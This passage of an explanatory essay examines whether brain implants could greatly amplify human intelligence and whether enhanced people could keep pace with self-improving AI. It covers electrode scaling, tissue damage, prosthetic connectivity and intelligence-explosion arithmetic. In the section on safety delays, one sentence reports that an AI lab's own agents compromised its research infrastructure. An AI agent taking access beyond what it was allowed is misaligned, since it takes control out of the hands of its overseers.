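The formula assumes that people would do the same work faster, but with less delay they might work differently. For example, a mathematician might need one minute to think of an approach and two minutes to type it into a proof-checking program and read the result. She could then test 20 approaches in an hour. With a perfect link and an instant checker, she could test 60. If each approach has a 2% chance of working, her chance of finding a proof within the hour would rise from 33% to 70%.

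So far she has only gained speed, because she could test the same 60 approaches in three hours at a keyboard. A faster link would also improve her thinking if typing makes her lose her thread, or if she leaves her odder ideas untested because testing is a nuisance. Both seem plausible, and this is probably the best reason to expect a faster link to make someone smarter as well as quicker. But she would still have to make each idea precise enough to check, which is often the hard part. Today's speech implants wouldn't help her, since Casey Harrell's takes about two seconds to finalize a sentence after he stops trying to speak.

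A faster link helps more when the computer does most of the thinking. Suppose an AI system does the main work of the one-hour task in 2 minutes. The person spends 4 minutes deciding what to ask and judging the answer, and still spends 6 minutes typing and reading. The task now takes 12 minutes, half of it spent on communication. A perfect link would cut the total to 6 minutes, doubling her speed. If the AI became instantaneous, the same link would make her 2.5 times as fast. These figures illustrate Musk's argument, and the arithmetic is sound.

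The speed-up of 2 assumes that all of her reading is communication, but much of reading is understanding. If she spends 4 of the 6 minutes working out what the answer means, a perfect link saves only the other 2, and the speed-up falls to 1.2. Jiang similarly expects implants in general to bring real gains at first and then diminishing returns, as forming and confirming thoughts becomes the limit.

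A faster link also matters less when the AI works alone for a long time. If someone spends 5 minutes describing a job, waits three hours while the AI does it, and reads the result in 10 minutes, cutting the describing and reading time to zero would make the whole process only 1.08 times as fast. A faster link could matter much more to someone who spends all day reading reports from twenty AIs and giving them instructions. How much she gained would depend on how carefully she read. She could also save time by approving reports she hadn't understood, with or without an implant.

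## What would an implant have to do to raise intelligence greatly?

To raise intelligence greatly, an implant would have to improve thinking itself, not just the brain's link to a computer. It might do this by adding connections between parts of one brain, joining two brains, connecting a brain to neurons grown in a laboratory, or passing some of the brain's signals through software and back. Most of these methods would need far more channels than today's implants have.

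### Wiring a brain to itself

The most detailed proposal comes from the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, in *Prosthetic connectivity* (2022). Surgeons would put recording electrodes in one area of the cortex and stimulating electrodes in another. When a neuron near a recording electrode fired, the device would send a signal by wire or radio to the stimulating electrodes, making neurons there fire too. The device would only relay signals, like an extra nerve fibre, and the brain would have to learn to use them. He suggests switching on a few connections at a time, so that any problems show up while they are still small.

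In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen expects wires linking distant parts of the brain to help because white matter takes up about half of a human's brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. Its long fibres use a lot of space and energy, so long-distance communication must have been very useful to our ancestors. If a lack of room kept evolution from adding more fibres, wires might provide the extra connections.

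He isn't certain that wires are more compact, and a single electrode thread is thicker than a typical nerve fibre. But one cable can carry signals from many neurons in turn. It takes 20 bits to identify which of a million neurons has just fired. If each fires ten times a second, that makes 200 million bits per second, which an ordinary network cable can handle. Sending signals over long distances is therefore easy, but at the ends of the cable every connection still needs an electrode close to the right neuron.

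The amount of white matter is also weaker evidence than it seems. Connections in a bigger brain have to cover longer distances, so they take up a larger share of the space even if no area is better connected. The fact that we evolved so many fibres suggests that they are valuable on average, but another million might add very little. Benson-Tilsen cites a figure of over 200 million fibres for the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, so a million more would increase it by half a percent at most. He guesses that a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million connections, but he doesn't derive the number, and it could easily be too low.

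His second idea, which might need only tens of thousands, is to connect brain areas that have few or no direct links. For example, a device could send signals from the prefrontal cortex, which is heavily involved in planning and abstract thought, to the visual cortex. A mathematician might then use her brain's powerful ability to spot visual patterns on her own reasoning. Or the motor cortex, which is good at assembling long sequences of movements, could be connected directly to the prefrontal cortex and learn to assemble sequences of thoughts.

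Benson-Tilsen calls all of this pure speculation and raises most of the objections himself. The visual cortex might extract only what abstract thought can already use. The brain may already make all the connections it can use, or people may be held back by how they think rather than by their wiring. He answers the last objection by arguing that inherited differences in intelligence must come from differences in the brain. That seems right, but those differences could be in almost anything, including synaptic chemistry, and needn't involve long-range connections.

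A more practical worry is that an electrode is a poor substitute for a synapse. Synapses often carry feedback to the sending neuron, which may matter for learning. Electrical stimulation is also much cruder than synaptic signaling, which may be why it made memory worse in several of the experiments on patients with epilepsy.

### Why evolution hasn't done it already

Algernon's law is a general argument against all simple ways of making brains smarter. If a change would raise intelligence without drawbacks, and evolution could have made it, we would probably have it already. The law is named after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically enhanced intelligence doesn't last. In Benson-Tilsen's version, any change evolution could have made but didn't must be neutral or harmful to reproductive success. So an intervention that raises intelligence must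 either have some other drawback or have been out of evolution's reach.

The law allows for exceptions. Evolution never had metal wires or radio, so their absence from animals is no evidence that they wouldn't help. A brain that burned more energy was also dangerous when food was scarce, but most people in rich countries could now easily eat a few hundred extra calories a day. And people may want things that evolution didn't select for, which Benson-Tilsen calls "disagreements with evolution" in a 2026 post on projects worth funding, *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see*. For example, adults might prefer to keep a child's readiness to explore new ways of thinking, even if settling into fixed habits once helped people survive.

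The exception for energy applies only to the implant, which can use as much electricity as its battery and the heat limits of the tissue allow. Neurons still need sugar and oxygen from the blood, and eating more doesn't make the blood deliver them faster.

The exception for wires covers only some of the proposals. Evolution couldn't have added many millions of connections without enlarging the skull, but it could have grown 20,000 fibres from the prefrontal cortex to the visual cortex, since they would take up hardly any room. If that link were useful, we would probably have it already. Algernon's law therefore counts most against the proposal that needs the fewest channels. The best reply is that evolution didn't select for skill at abstract mathematics, so it may have passed over a link that would help with proofs and slightly harm eyesight. That's possible, but then someone who wants the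 link should expect it to weaken some other ability.

### Two brains, or a brain and a dish

Benson-Tilsen also suggests connecting two people's brains through thousands of electrodes in each. He argues that one person who could think with two brains would be much smarter, and that two connected people might get some of the same benefit. They could exchange thoughts that neither could put into words. He thinks this might take roughly ten thousand connections, about a hundredth as many as rewiring a single brain, and that the smaller number alone makes it worth trying.

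He concedes that the result may not be much better than conversation. Two mathematicians at a blackboard can already pool what they know, and they spend most of their time understanding each other's ideas rather than hearing them. The halves of a single brain work together so well partly because they developed together, joined by the fibres of the corpus callosum. Two adults linked by 10,000 connections would have one for every 20,000 of those fibres, and their brains would not have developed together. Researchers have so far sent only simple signals between brains, so we don't know whether richer links would lead to anything like joint thought.

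A brain could instead connect to neurons kept alive outside the body. This tissue could grow larger than a skull allows, and engineers could wire it in ways that wouldn't fit inside one. In an experiment called DishBrain, neurons in a dish learned to play a crude version of the video game *Pong*. But a person's cortex becomes useful through years of development in a body, and no one knows how to reproduce that development in a dish. The brain would also have to communicate with the tissue through electrodes, and that connection would limit the tissue's usefulness however large it grew, just as it would with Kurzweil's ever-faster computers.

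### Why knowledge can't simply be downloaded

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that each brain develops its own way of storing concepts, so an implant could not simply download a language or a branch of mathematics, as people often imagine. The neurons that represent "prime number" in one person depend on that person's genes, experiences and luck, and copying the pattern into someone else's brain would produce nonsense.

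Recent work on movement suggests that brains have more in common than this might imply. Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues trained a single model, NDT3, on 2,000 hours of data from more than 30 monkeys and six people. Neuralink adapted a cursor decoder from its ninth participant for its second. According to The News' *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours*, the company left 99% of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) unchanged, and the adapted decoder still beat the second participant's existing one.

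But movement is the easy case, because everyone's motor cortex controls much the same kind of arm and a cursor moves in only two dimensions. Even so, the software needed some fitting to the new person. Brain scans also show that people's responses to the same film or story partly line up once software has learned to match one brain to another. However, each point in a scan averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so scans reveal a shared layout for broad topics but little about which cells to stimulate.

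Writing knowledge into the brain is also a different problem from reading it. The brain stores knowledge mainly in the strength of its synapses, while a stimulator makes neurons fire, which changes synapses only gradually and indirectly. Even if an implant could reproduce in a student's brain the exact activity of a professor thinking about a theorem, the student wouldn't have the hundreds of definitions and examples that the activity depends on. An implant might one day speed up teaching, but the student would still have to learn that material.

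The pattern also changes over time within one person. The signals an implant records drift, so a decoder gets worse in the days after it is trained, as Łysoń (2026) explains in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*. Training on long recordings helps. For some users, recalibration has fallen from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week, according to a Neuralink post quoted by ETV Bharat in October 2026. Drift is a serious problem for another of Benson-Tilsen's ideas, saving a state of mind and replaying it later. If a mathematician recorded the moment when a problem finally made sense, replaying the same stimulation a month later might not bring that state back.

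### Putting software in the loop

An implant's software could process signals as well as relay them. For example, a machine-learning model could read the activity of some neurons, learn to predict it up to five seconds ahead, and send the predictions to other neurons. Benson-Tilsen compares this to a more powerful cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps anticipate the results of movements. The brain could hand over whatever was easy for the model to learn and concentrate on the rest.

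*How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (Stevenson and Kording, 2011) examined how accurately software can predict one neuron's spikes from the activity of others, which is related to how well such a model could predict. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of neurons recorded, according to *Revisiting the Moore’s law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* (Musacchio, 2026). On that pattern, going from 1,000 neurons to 2,000 improves accuracy as much as going from 500,000 to a million. Accuracy should level off once the recordings include most of the relevant inputs.

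Even perfect predictions might not help much with hard problems. A model that learns from a mathematician's brain learns to do what her brain was about to do anyway. It might get her to the same result a few seconds sooner, even if that result is a dead end. Hampson's memory prosthesis had the same limit.

To get past this, the software would have to contribute something the brain can't produce. One proposal, borrowed from reservoir computing, is to run the neural signals through a large variety of complicated functions and let the brain find out which outputs are useful. Another is to feed the brain the internal activity of a capable AI system. Benson-Tilsen is more doubtful in his later *Overview*, where he says the basic problem is that programmers don't know what transformations would be useful to a mind. He prefers links between neurons because neurons can already organise themselves,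 and he dismisses ordinary brain-computer interfaces as "weaksauce".

That may be too harsh, because AI developers have built very capable systems without understanding how those systems represent things, and an implant could perhaps tune itself by trial and error too. But training an AI takes an enormous number of trials with a clear measure of success. A person can attempt only a few hard problems a day, and it might take weeks to tell whether a change in the software had made her better at them.

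### From a thousand channels to a million

Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections. Neuralink's N1 has 1,024 electrodes, and that number would have to double about ten times to reach a million.

Stevenson and Kording provide the best-known estimate of how long that might take. They examined 56 studies from five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled every 7.4 years. They predicted recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years, and Musacchio confirms that such recordings are now routine in laboratories. Stevenson later shortened the doubling time to six years, according to xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021). The table shows how long it would take to go from 1,024 channels to three larger numbers at these two rates and at the two-year doubling familiar from computer chips.

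| Channels | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7.4 years | Every 6 years | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 24 years | 20 years | 7 years |
| 25,000 | 4.6 | 34 years | 28 years | 9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 73 years | 60 years | 20 years |

The trend comes mostly from animal experiments, and it counts neurons rather than electrodes. Electrode counts in human implants have grown slightly faster. A trial published in 2006 used 96 electrodes, and Noland Arbaugh received 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every five years. These two data points suggest that the laboratory figure isn't wildly wrong for people, though they are too few to establish a trend.

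But a million working connections would take more than a million electrodes. Hahn et al. (2025) analysed 20 arrays in 14 people and found that, on average, only 35.6% of the electrodes picked up spikes, though that share fell very little over the years. Each connection also needs a recording site and a stimulating site. If these are separate electrodes and only 35.6% of each kind work, a million connections would need about 5.6 million electrodes, or 12.4 doublings. That would take 92 years at the historical rate and 25 at the rate of computer chips.

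Neuralink's plans are much faster than any of these. In 2025 the company presented a roadmap to a "whole brain interface" by 2028, as Chang and Chen reported in *Neuralink implants BCI in 7 patients, unveils roadmap for whole brain interface*. The planned steps were 3,000 channels, then 10,000, then more than 25,000, according to McGill's *2026 Annual Report*. Musk has said that an implant with three times the capability might be ready in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* (2026). But at the end of October, Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* still described the implant as having 1,024 electrodes. To reach 25,000 by the end of 2028, Neuralink would have to double that number about every five months.

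Laboratory gains in electrode count are slow to reach patients. Scientific American reported that Neuralink had arrays with up to 3,072 electrodes at its first public demonstration in 2019, but these connected to external equipment through a USB port. The N1 has a third as many electrodes but is wireless and fully implanted, which makes it more useful to a patient and harder to build.

Other companies have set lower targets or count something different. In early 2024, Precision Neuroscience used four of its films to place 4,096 electrodes on the surface of a patient's brain for a short time during surgery, according to IFLScience. Paradromics put 421 microwires into the motor cortex of a woman who had lost her speech, according to Live in the Future. Sumner Norman, a neuroengineer who has worked on ultrasound as an alternative to electrodes, expects devices for people to have hundreds or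 thousands of channels over about five years, and tens of thousands at best. Norman says electrodes "struggle to scale quickly".

Neuralink could beat the historical trend, since much of that trend dates from when academic laboratories built electrodes on small budgets. But even if it meets its target of 25,000 channels per implant, a million channels would take forty implants in one head.

### The butcher number

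Electrodes kill some of the neurons around them. The number of neurons an electrode destroys for each one it records is called the butcher number, a term Norman credits to Markus Meister. *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons* (Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues, 2025) estimates it for a wide range of designs. The estimates are about 190 to 290 for the stiff Utah arrays used in many human trials, 8.3 for a flexible probe with 3,072 recording sites, and 1.6 to 4.3 for carbon-fibre electrodes. Recording nearly every neuron without badly disturbing the brain would require a butcher number below 0.05.

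An implant with a million channels wouldn't need to do so little damage. If each channel recorded one neuron and killed 16, the implant would destroy 16 million of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, or 0.1%. It would destroy between 1% and 2% at the Utah array's rate, and about 0.01% at the rate of the best carbon fibres.

A loss of 0.1% might not be noticeable if it were spread evenly, but the electrodes would go where the designers wanted connections. If they all went into 1% of the cortex, a tenth of the neurons there would die, in a part the owner especially wanted to improve. These estimates cover only the damage from insertion. Scar tissue can kill more cells later, and Kaszás and colleagues report that most neurons within 100 micrometres of a rigid probe may disappear. The damage varies a good deal with the design. *Time Stability and Coherence Analysis of Multiunit, Single-Unit and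 Local Field Potential* found 51% fewer neurons than normal within that distance of an electrode tip. In rats with carbon fibres less than 7 micrometres thick, *Post-explant profiling of subcellular-scale carbon fiber intracortical electrodes and surrounding neurons* found an 18% loss near the implant.

Thinner probes are better, but Kaszás and colleagues think the physics of insertion limits how thin they can be. A very thin, soft thread bends instead of entering the brain, so a stiffer needle has to carry it in, and the needle does damage of its own. Carbon fibres are stiff enough to go in unaided, but each has a single recording site, and researchers have so far built arrays of only about 64 fibres. Engineers would need about 600 probes, each less than 5 micrometres thick and with 50 electrodes, to record every neuron in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex while displacing less than 1%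 of the tissue.

### Ways round the electrode

Other methods avoid putting so many wires in the brain. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) compared electrical, optical, magnetic and molecular ways of recording a whole mouse brain, and concluded that all of them would have to improve by orders of magnitude.

Ultrasound can reach deep into the brain from outside it. A scanner reads activity by detecting small changes in blood flow, which increases where neurons are active, and a focused beam writes by changing the activity of a spot a few millimetres across. Both methods are far too coarse for prosthetic connectivity, because blood flow takes a second or more to respond and even a small spot contains many thousands of neurons. The skull also distorts the sound, so the clearest images need an opening in the bone. Ultrasound looks better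 suited to adjusting a whole region, as deep brain stimulation does for attention, and might do that with much less risk.

Genetically modifying neurons would give much finer control than electrodes, which excite whatever cells are nearby. A virus carries a gene into chosen cells, which then make a protein that responds to light or glows when the cell is active. A device can then use light to switch particular types of cell on or off. Researchers use this method widely in animals. But brain tissue scatters light, so reaching deeper layers still requires putting light sources or detectors inside the brain. A healthy person would also have to accept a permanent genetic change to their brain cells.

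Neurons might be able to record their own activity by writing it into strands of DNA, a method called a molecular ticker tape. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, suggested that molecular biology could advance faster than computer chips and leave scientists with more brain data than they could interpret. A ticker tape could be very useful for studying how brains work, but someone has to extract the DNA to read it, so it can't carry a thought from one brain area to another while the person is thinking.

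Living-cell electrodes, also called biohybrids, fit prosthetic connectivity best. Engineers load a device with neurons and place it on the brain, where the neurons grow fibres into the tissue and form synapses. The fibres are thin enough to grow between existing cells, so the butcher number could in principle be close to zero. Real synapses would also supply the feedback that metal electrodes lack. Vinge's proposal for animal embryos also let the brain do the fine wiring, but biohybrids might work in adults.

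The grafted cells have to survive, avoid attack by the immune system, and connect to something useful. The device also needs a way to exchange signals with each cell. Kaszás and colleagues call the approach promising but say it hasn't overcome these major obstacles to a working, scalable interface. Benson-Tilsen listed it in his 2026 post among the ideas he would most like to hear about, but said he still didn't know how a brain interface would greatly raise intelligence.

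Researchers could reduce some of that uncertainty well before anyone builds an implant with a million channels. They could add ten thousand connections between two barely linked areas of a monkey's cortex, wait for the animal to adapt, and test it on problems it had never seen. If several such links made no difference to performance, the case for adding a million would be much weaker.

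## Could enhanced people outpace machine intelligence?

Enhanced people would probably fall behind machines unless AI progress stopped for decades. Researchers who became smarter through an implant could help design a better one, then use that one to design another, and in principle this loop could keep accelerating. But each round would need brain surgery and years of testing, while AI developers release better models every few months.

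### Good's argument, for machines and for people

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it, and that it would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century.

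A participant in *SRG 4*, the online reading group on Bostrom's book, replaced "machine" with "person" in the argument. Improving people is also an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent person could produce even better people, who could do the same. The steps are identical, so anyone who accepts only one version has to explain how people and machines differ.

Both versions start with a person or machine already far more intelligent than any human today. For people, that means strong amplification, which nobody knows how to achieve. An implant that made one neuroscientist 20% better at her job would hardly speed up the field, because she would be one of thousands working on the problem.

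Another participant pointed out that even a person much cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann couldn't become an expert in everything, because learning takes time and memory is finite. Enhancing one genius therefore wouldn't be enough to develop an implant, which requires chip designers, materials scientists, surgeons and immunologists as well as neuroscientists. This limits machines less, since developers can run many copies of a model and give each a different part of the work.

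A third objection is that being the cleverest of your kind doesn't guarantee that you can make something cleverer. A wasp could be far better than any other wasp at everything wasps do and still be unable to build a simple computer. The objection applies to machines as well, but people have repeatedly made AI systems more capable, and they have not yet made an implant that improves general reasoning.

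The human version also has a weak second step, because improving people is only partly intellectual work. A brilliant engineer might think of a better electrode in an afternoon, but she would still have to wait years to find out whether it lasts in a living brain. AI developers also depend on slow physical work, such as building chip factories and data centres, but they can make many improvements in software alone.

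### One round or twenty

Bostrom describes the speed of such a loop with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. He thought the recalcitrance of brain-computer interfaces was very high initially, but might fall sharply if implants somehow became easy to insert and to connect closely with the cortex. In the long run, he expected progress to be about as hard as for AI, because most of the combined system's intelligence would be in the computer.

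The length of each round of improvement matters as much as the gain. Suppose each round multiplies ability by 1.2 for both people and machines, but takes ten years with implants and six months for machines. After a decade, people would have completed one round and be 1.2 times as able as when they started. Machines would have completed twenty rounds and be about 38 times as able (1.2²⁰).

No test could show that one mind is 38 times as able as another, so the figure only illustrates compounding. But ten years is a reasonable guess for one round of implant development. Neuralink publicly showed its electrode arrays in 2019, and patients probably won't be able to buy an N1 before 2030. Enhanced researchers could get their implants earlier by joining trials, as Noland Arbaugh did in 2024. Even with five-year rounds, they would reach only 1.44 times their starting ability in a decade.

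The result depends mostly on how many rounds of improvement each side completes. To match people who gain 20% in a decade, machines would need to gain 0.9% every six months. If the implant doubled people's ability, machines would need to gain 3.5% every six months. A single implant round would have to multiply ability by 38 to match twenty machine rounds at 20% each.

A career also has room for only a few rounds of implants. A scientist who got her first implant at 30 and replaced it every ten years would have her third brain operation at 50. By then she would be about 1.7 times as able as she was at the start.

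In the model, every round takes the same time, but in Good's argument better designers also work faster. If the length of a round shrinks in proportion to ability, the machines' second round takes five months instead of six, the third takes a little over four, and so on. However many rounds there are, they never take more than three years in total. Mathematically, ability becomes infinite at the three-year mark, though in practice some limit, such as a shortage of chips or electricity, would prevent that. The same calculation for people gives 60 years, and it holds only if greater intelligence also made wounds heal faster and clinical trials finish sooner.

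The other doubtful assumption is that gains stay constant. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is mainly about how much further improvement a mind gets by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. The table shows what happens if the first round brings a 20% gain and later gains shrink.

| Size of later gains | People after 10 years | People after 50 years | Machines after 10 years |
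|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 38 |
| Each a tenth smaller than the last | 1.2 | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Each half the last | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.46 |

If each gain is half the size of the last, neither people nor machines improve much, and people almost catch up after 50 years. So enhanced people could stay close to machines if both soon reached similar limits. But there is little reason to expect similar limits, because machines can grow in ways that brains can't.

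### Why a machine is easier to improve

AI's biggest advantage over enhanced people is that it can be copied. When developers improve a model, they can run the new version on every suitable computer they own. Each person who gets an improved implant needs surgery and then has to learn to use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that developers could run about 25 times as many AIs of a given ability each year as the year before, because each AI would need about a tenth of the computing power and the total available would grow about 2.5 times. Total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

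Computers also run faster than brains. Bostrom notes that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor performs about two billion cycles. The brain makes up for this by doing a huge number of things at once, but it is slow at long calculations in which each step depends on the one before. An implant could pass such calculations to a computer, but the person's brain would still run at its old speed.

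The skull limits how many neurons a person can have, while a computer can fill a warehouse. The benefit of extra hardware outside the head would again depend on its connection to the brain.

Testing a change to a model is also quick and reversible. Developers can try the change on a copy and delete the copy if it gets worse. Surgeons can't test an implant on a copy of the patient, and a mistake could leave someone without speech or memory. That risk is why regulators ask for years of evidence about implants, and it would justify gathering the evidence even if nobody required it.

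AI developers do face safety delays. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one stage of training on its newest models for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Stricter rules could make such delays much longer, but at present the delays are short compared with the 12 to 18 months the FDA may take just to review an implant after its trial ends.

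Machines are cheaper than brain implants only when comparing the cost of adding one more mind. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and other projects in 2026, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). No implant company spends close to that much. But the price of using a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell about 500-fold in less than three years, from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The price of brain surgery will not fall that quickly.

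### Bostrom's five routes

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared five ways of reaching an intellect far beyond ours. The first is to build AI directly. The second is to emulate a human brain by scanning thin slices of a preserved one, working out its connections and running the resulting model on a computer. The third is to improve human cognition biologically, most promisingly by selecting embryos. The fourth is to link brains to computers, and the fifth is to build networks and institutions that let large groups think better together.

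According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected only AI and brain emulation to lead to full superintelligence. Biological enhancement might produce a weak form of it, and better organisations might mainly help people develop the other technologies. He thought brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence at all.

Bostrom ranks the routes by their ultimate limits as well as their speed. Embryo selection, for example, is slow because the children have to grow up, but even a fast method of improving brains would still face the limits of biology. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that the limits of machines far exceed those of a biological cortex "however far enhanced".

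Bostrom added that enhancing people would make machines overtake them sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes enhancement will let people outpace machines. A gifted researcher with a new implant can choose to work on the next implant or the next AI system, and AI research offers quicker results and probably better pay. Enhancement could therefore shorten each round of AI improvement more than each round of implant improvement. Bostrom still found enhancement attractive because he thought more competent people would handle the arrival of machine intelligence better.

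### A 747 or a very large bird

Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was much easier than building AI, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that starting with a working brain might be no advantage. He compared it to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747, which would be harder than building the plane from scratch, hard as that is. The bird can already fly, but engineers would have to understand flight to know what to change as it grows, and once they did, they would no longer need the bird.

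Yudkowsky's main example was more extreme than an implant: scanning a person into a computer and upgrading the copy. He argued that anyone with the computing power and knowledge of the brain to do this could have built an AI first. But some of his other objections also apply to implants. The parts of the brain evolved to work together within narrow limits, and small chemical changes can cause serious mental illness, so a large improvement might drive a person mad. He also feared that regulators wouldn't allow the experiments. And he pointed out that raising an average person's IQ to 140 doesn't help with problems that the cleverest people alive haven't solved, since it would be simpler to recruit someone who already has an IQ of 140.

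The analogy is weaker for devices that rely on the brain to adapt. Nobody understands how the brain produces speech, yet Casey Harrell's implant turns his attempts to speak into words. Benson-Tilsen hopes that a brain could also learn to use new connections without anyone knowing in advance what they should carry. If that worked, the brain's own learning would replace much of the engineering. Yudkowsky said he wasn't strongly confident that AI was easier or safer than enhancement, and that he might switch jobs if someone found an enhancement that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

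Vinge also offered a possible precedent, which he admitted was conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had suggested that biological life began as an add-on to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. If so, something far more capable developed by attaching itself to something that already worked. But in this account, biological life eventually stopped needing the crystals, which isn't encouraging for people who hope to remain the important part of a partnership with machines.

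Vinge's best point is that people start with abilities that machines still lack. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Naam writes that even the most powerful models need far more training data than humans do, have trouble learning reliably from experience, and fail at some tasks that people find easy. An enhanced person would already have these strengths. Leading AI companies also still do their research in the kind of human-computer teams that Vinge recommended.

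Even so, building machine intelligence has turned out to be easier than Yudkowsky's argument required. In his analogy, the engineer had to understand flight before building the aircraft, but AI developers have built working systems without a comparable understanding of intelligence.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

By December 2026, machines were far ahead of people in some fields. Naam considers them narrowly superintelligent in games and the most formal parts of mathematics, and he mentions an AI-generated proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AI research itself is the most important field for Good's argument, and the evidence there is mixed.

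OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 working days of AI effort for each working day of human effort. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing power had grown too.

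People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that OpenAI's models could complete research tasks without help 80% of the time only if the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes. This figure is a good measure of how close AI is to working alone, but it understates how useful AI is to researchers, because an assistant who needs one correction during a day's work still saves most of the day.

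Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant overall speed-up in AI research, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work. An internal index based on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, 30% faster than the previous 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Half a year of data may be too little to detect a real change.

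According to Mint, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said at the end of November that AI was speeding up model development by helping to develop its successors. He has an interest in making his company's models sound impressive, but he also knew about work done after the October report.

A runaway would also need AI with good judgement about which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026) tests this on eight new AI research problems by comparing how efficiently models and human experts use computing power when they propose experiments. But choosing experiments for a set problem is easier than deciding which problems are worth years of work. OpenAI says that people at the company still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

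Broader measures of what AI can do show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by models that reason at length before answering. People developed those models, so the finding doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration.

Naam estimates that the effect of AI on its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether automating AI research would lead to rapid acceleration, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. The answer greatly affects how soon superintelligence might arrive, but it matters much less for the comparison with implants. Machines can stay ahead of enhanced people without an intelligence explosion if they keep improving every few months, whether the improvements come from AI, human researchers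 or more chips.

Enhanced people could get ahead only if AI progress stopped and stayed stopped. At a gain of 20% per ten-year round, people would need 200 years to make the gain that machines in the model make in ten years. Governments could stop AI development to give people time, but the pause would have to last much longer than most people imagine, or the implants would have to be much better than the model assumes.

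### Could AI design the implants?

Yudkowsky suggested building AI first and then using it to enhance humans. AI might improve brain implants in this way. According to Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, progress on prosthetic connectivity seems to depend mainly on detailed biological engineering of the kind implant companies already do. AI could help with much of this work by designing electrodes, searching for materials that cause less scarring, and finding patterns in neural recordings.

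AI would have more trouble shortening the experiments than the design and analysis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, but with smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Implants depend on such experiments too. Suppose each ten-year round of implant development takes four years of design and analysis and six years of animal tests, human trials and regulatory review. If AI did all the design and analysis instantly, each round would still take six years, and people's intelligence would rise by about 36% in a decade instead of 20%.

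AI could shorten the other six years somewhat by choosing better experiments and running more of them at once. A good enough simulation of the brain could replace many tests. But a simulation that accurately predicted how an implant would change someone's reasoning would have to reason much as that person does. Its makers would be close to achieving brain emulation, one of Bostrom's two routes to full superintelligence.

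AI might help more by making each round's gain larger. The biggest obstacle to strong amplification is that nobody knows which connections would make a person think better. An AI that was much better at neuroscience than any human might work this out, and a single implant could then raise intelligence more than ten rounds of human trial and error. It might also find a way to do without electrodes, for example by making living neurons grow the connections.

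An AI that good at neuroscience would probably be at least as good at AI research, where it could test its ideas in hours or weeks. So an AI that made strong enhancement possible would most likely already be superintelligent or soon become so. This might not hold if developers built a system that was highly skilled in biology but little else, or if AI progress stopped after such a system had been built.

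OpenAI's target suggests the same order. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about two years before a patient with ALS is likely to be able to buy an N1. It could miss that date by several years and still build one before anyone has an implant that improves a healthy person's reasoning. People might still want strong enhancement after superintelligence arrived, but they would not be the first minds to exceed the human level.

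## Would merging with AI keep humans in control?

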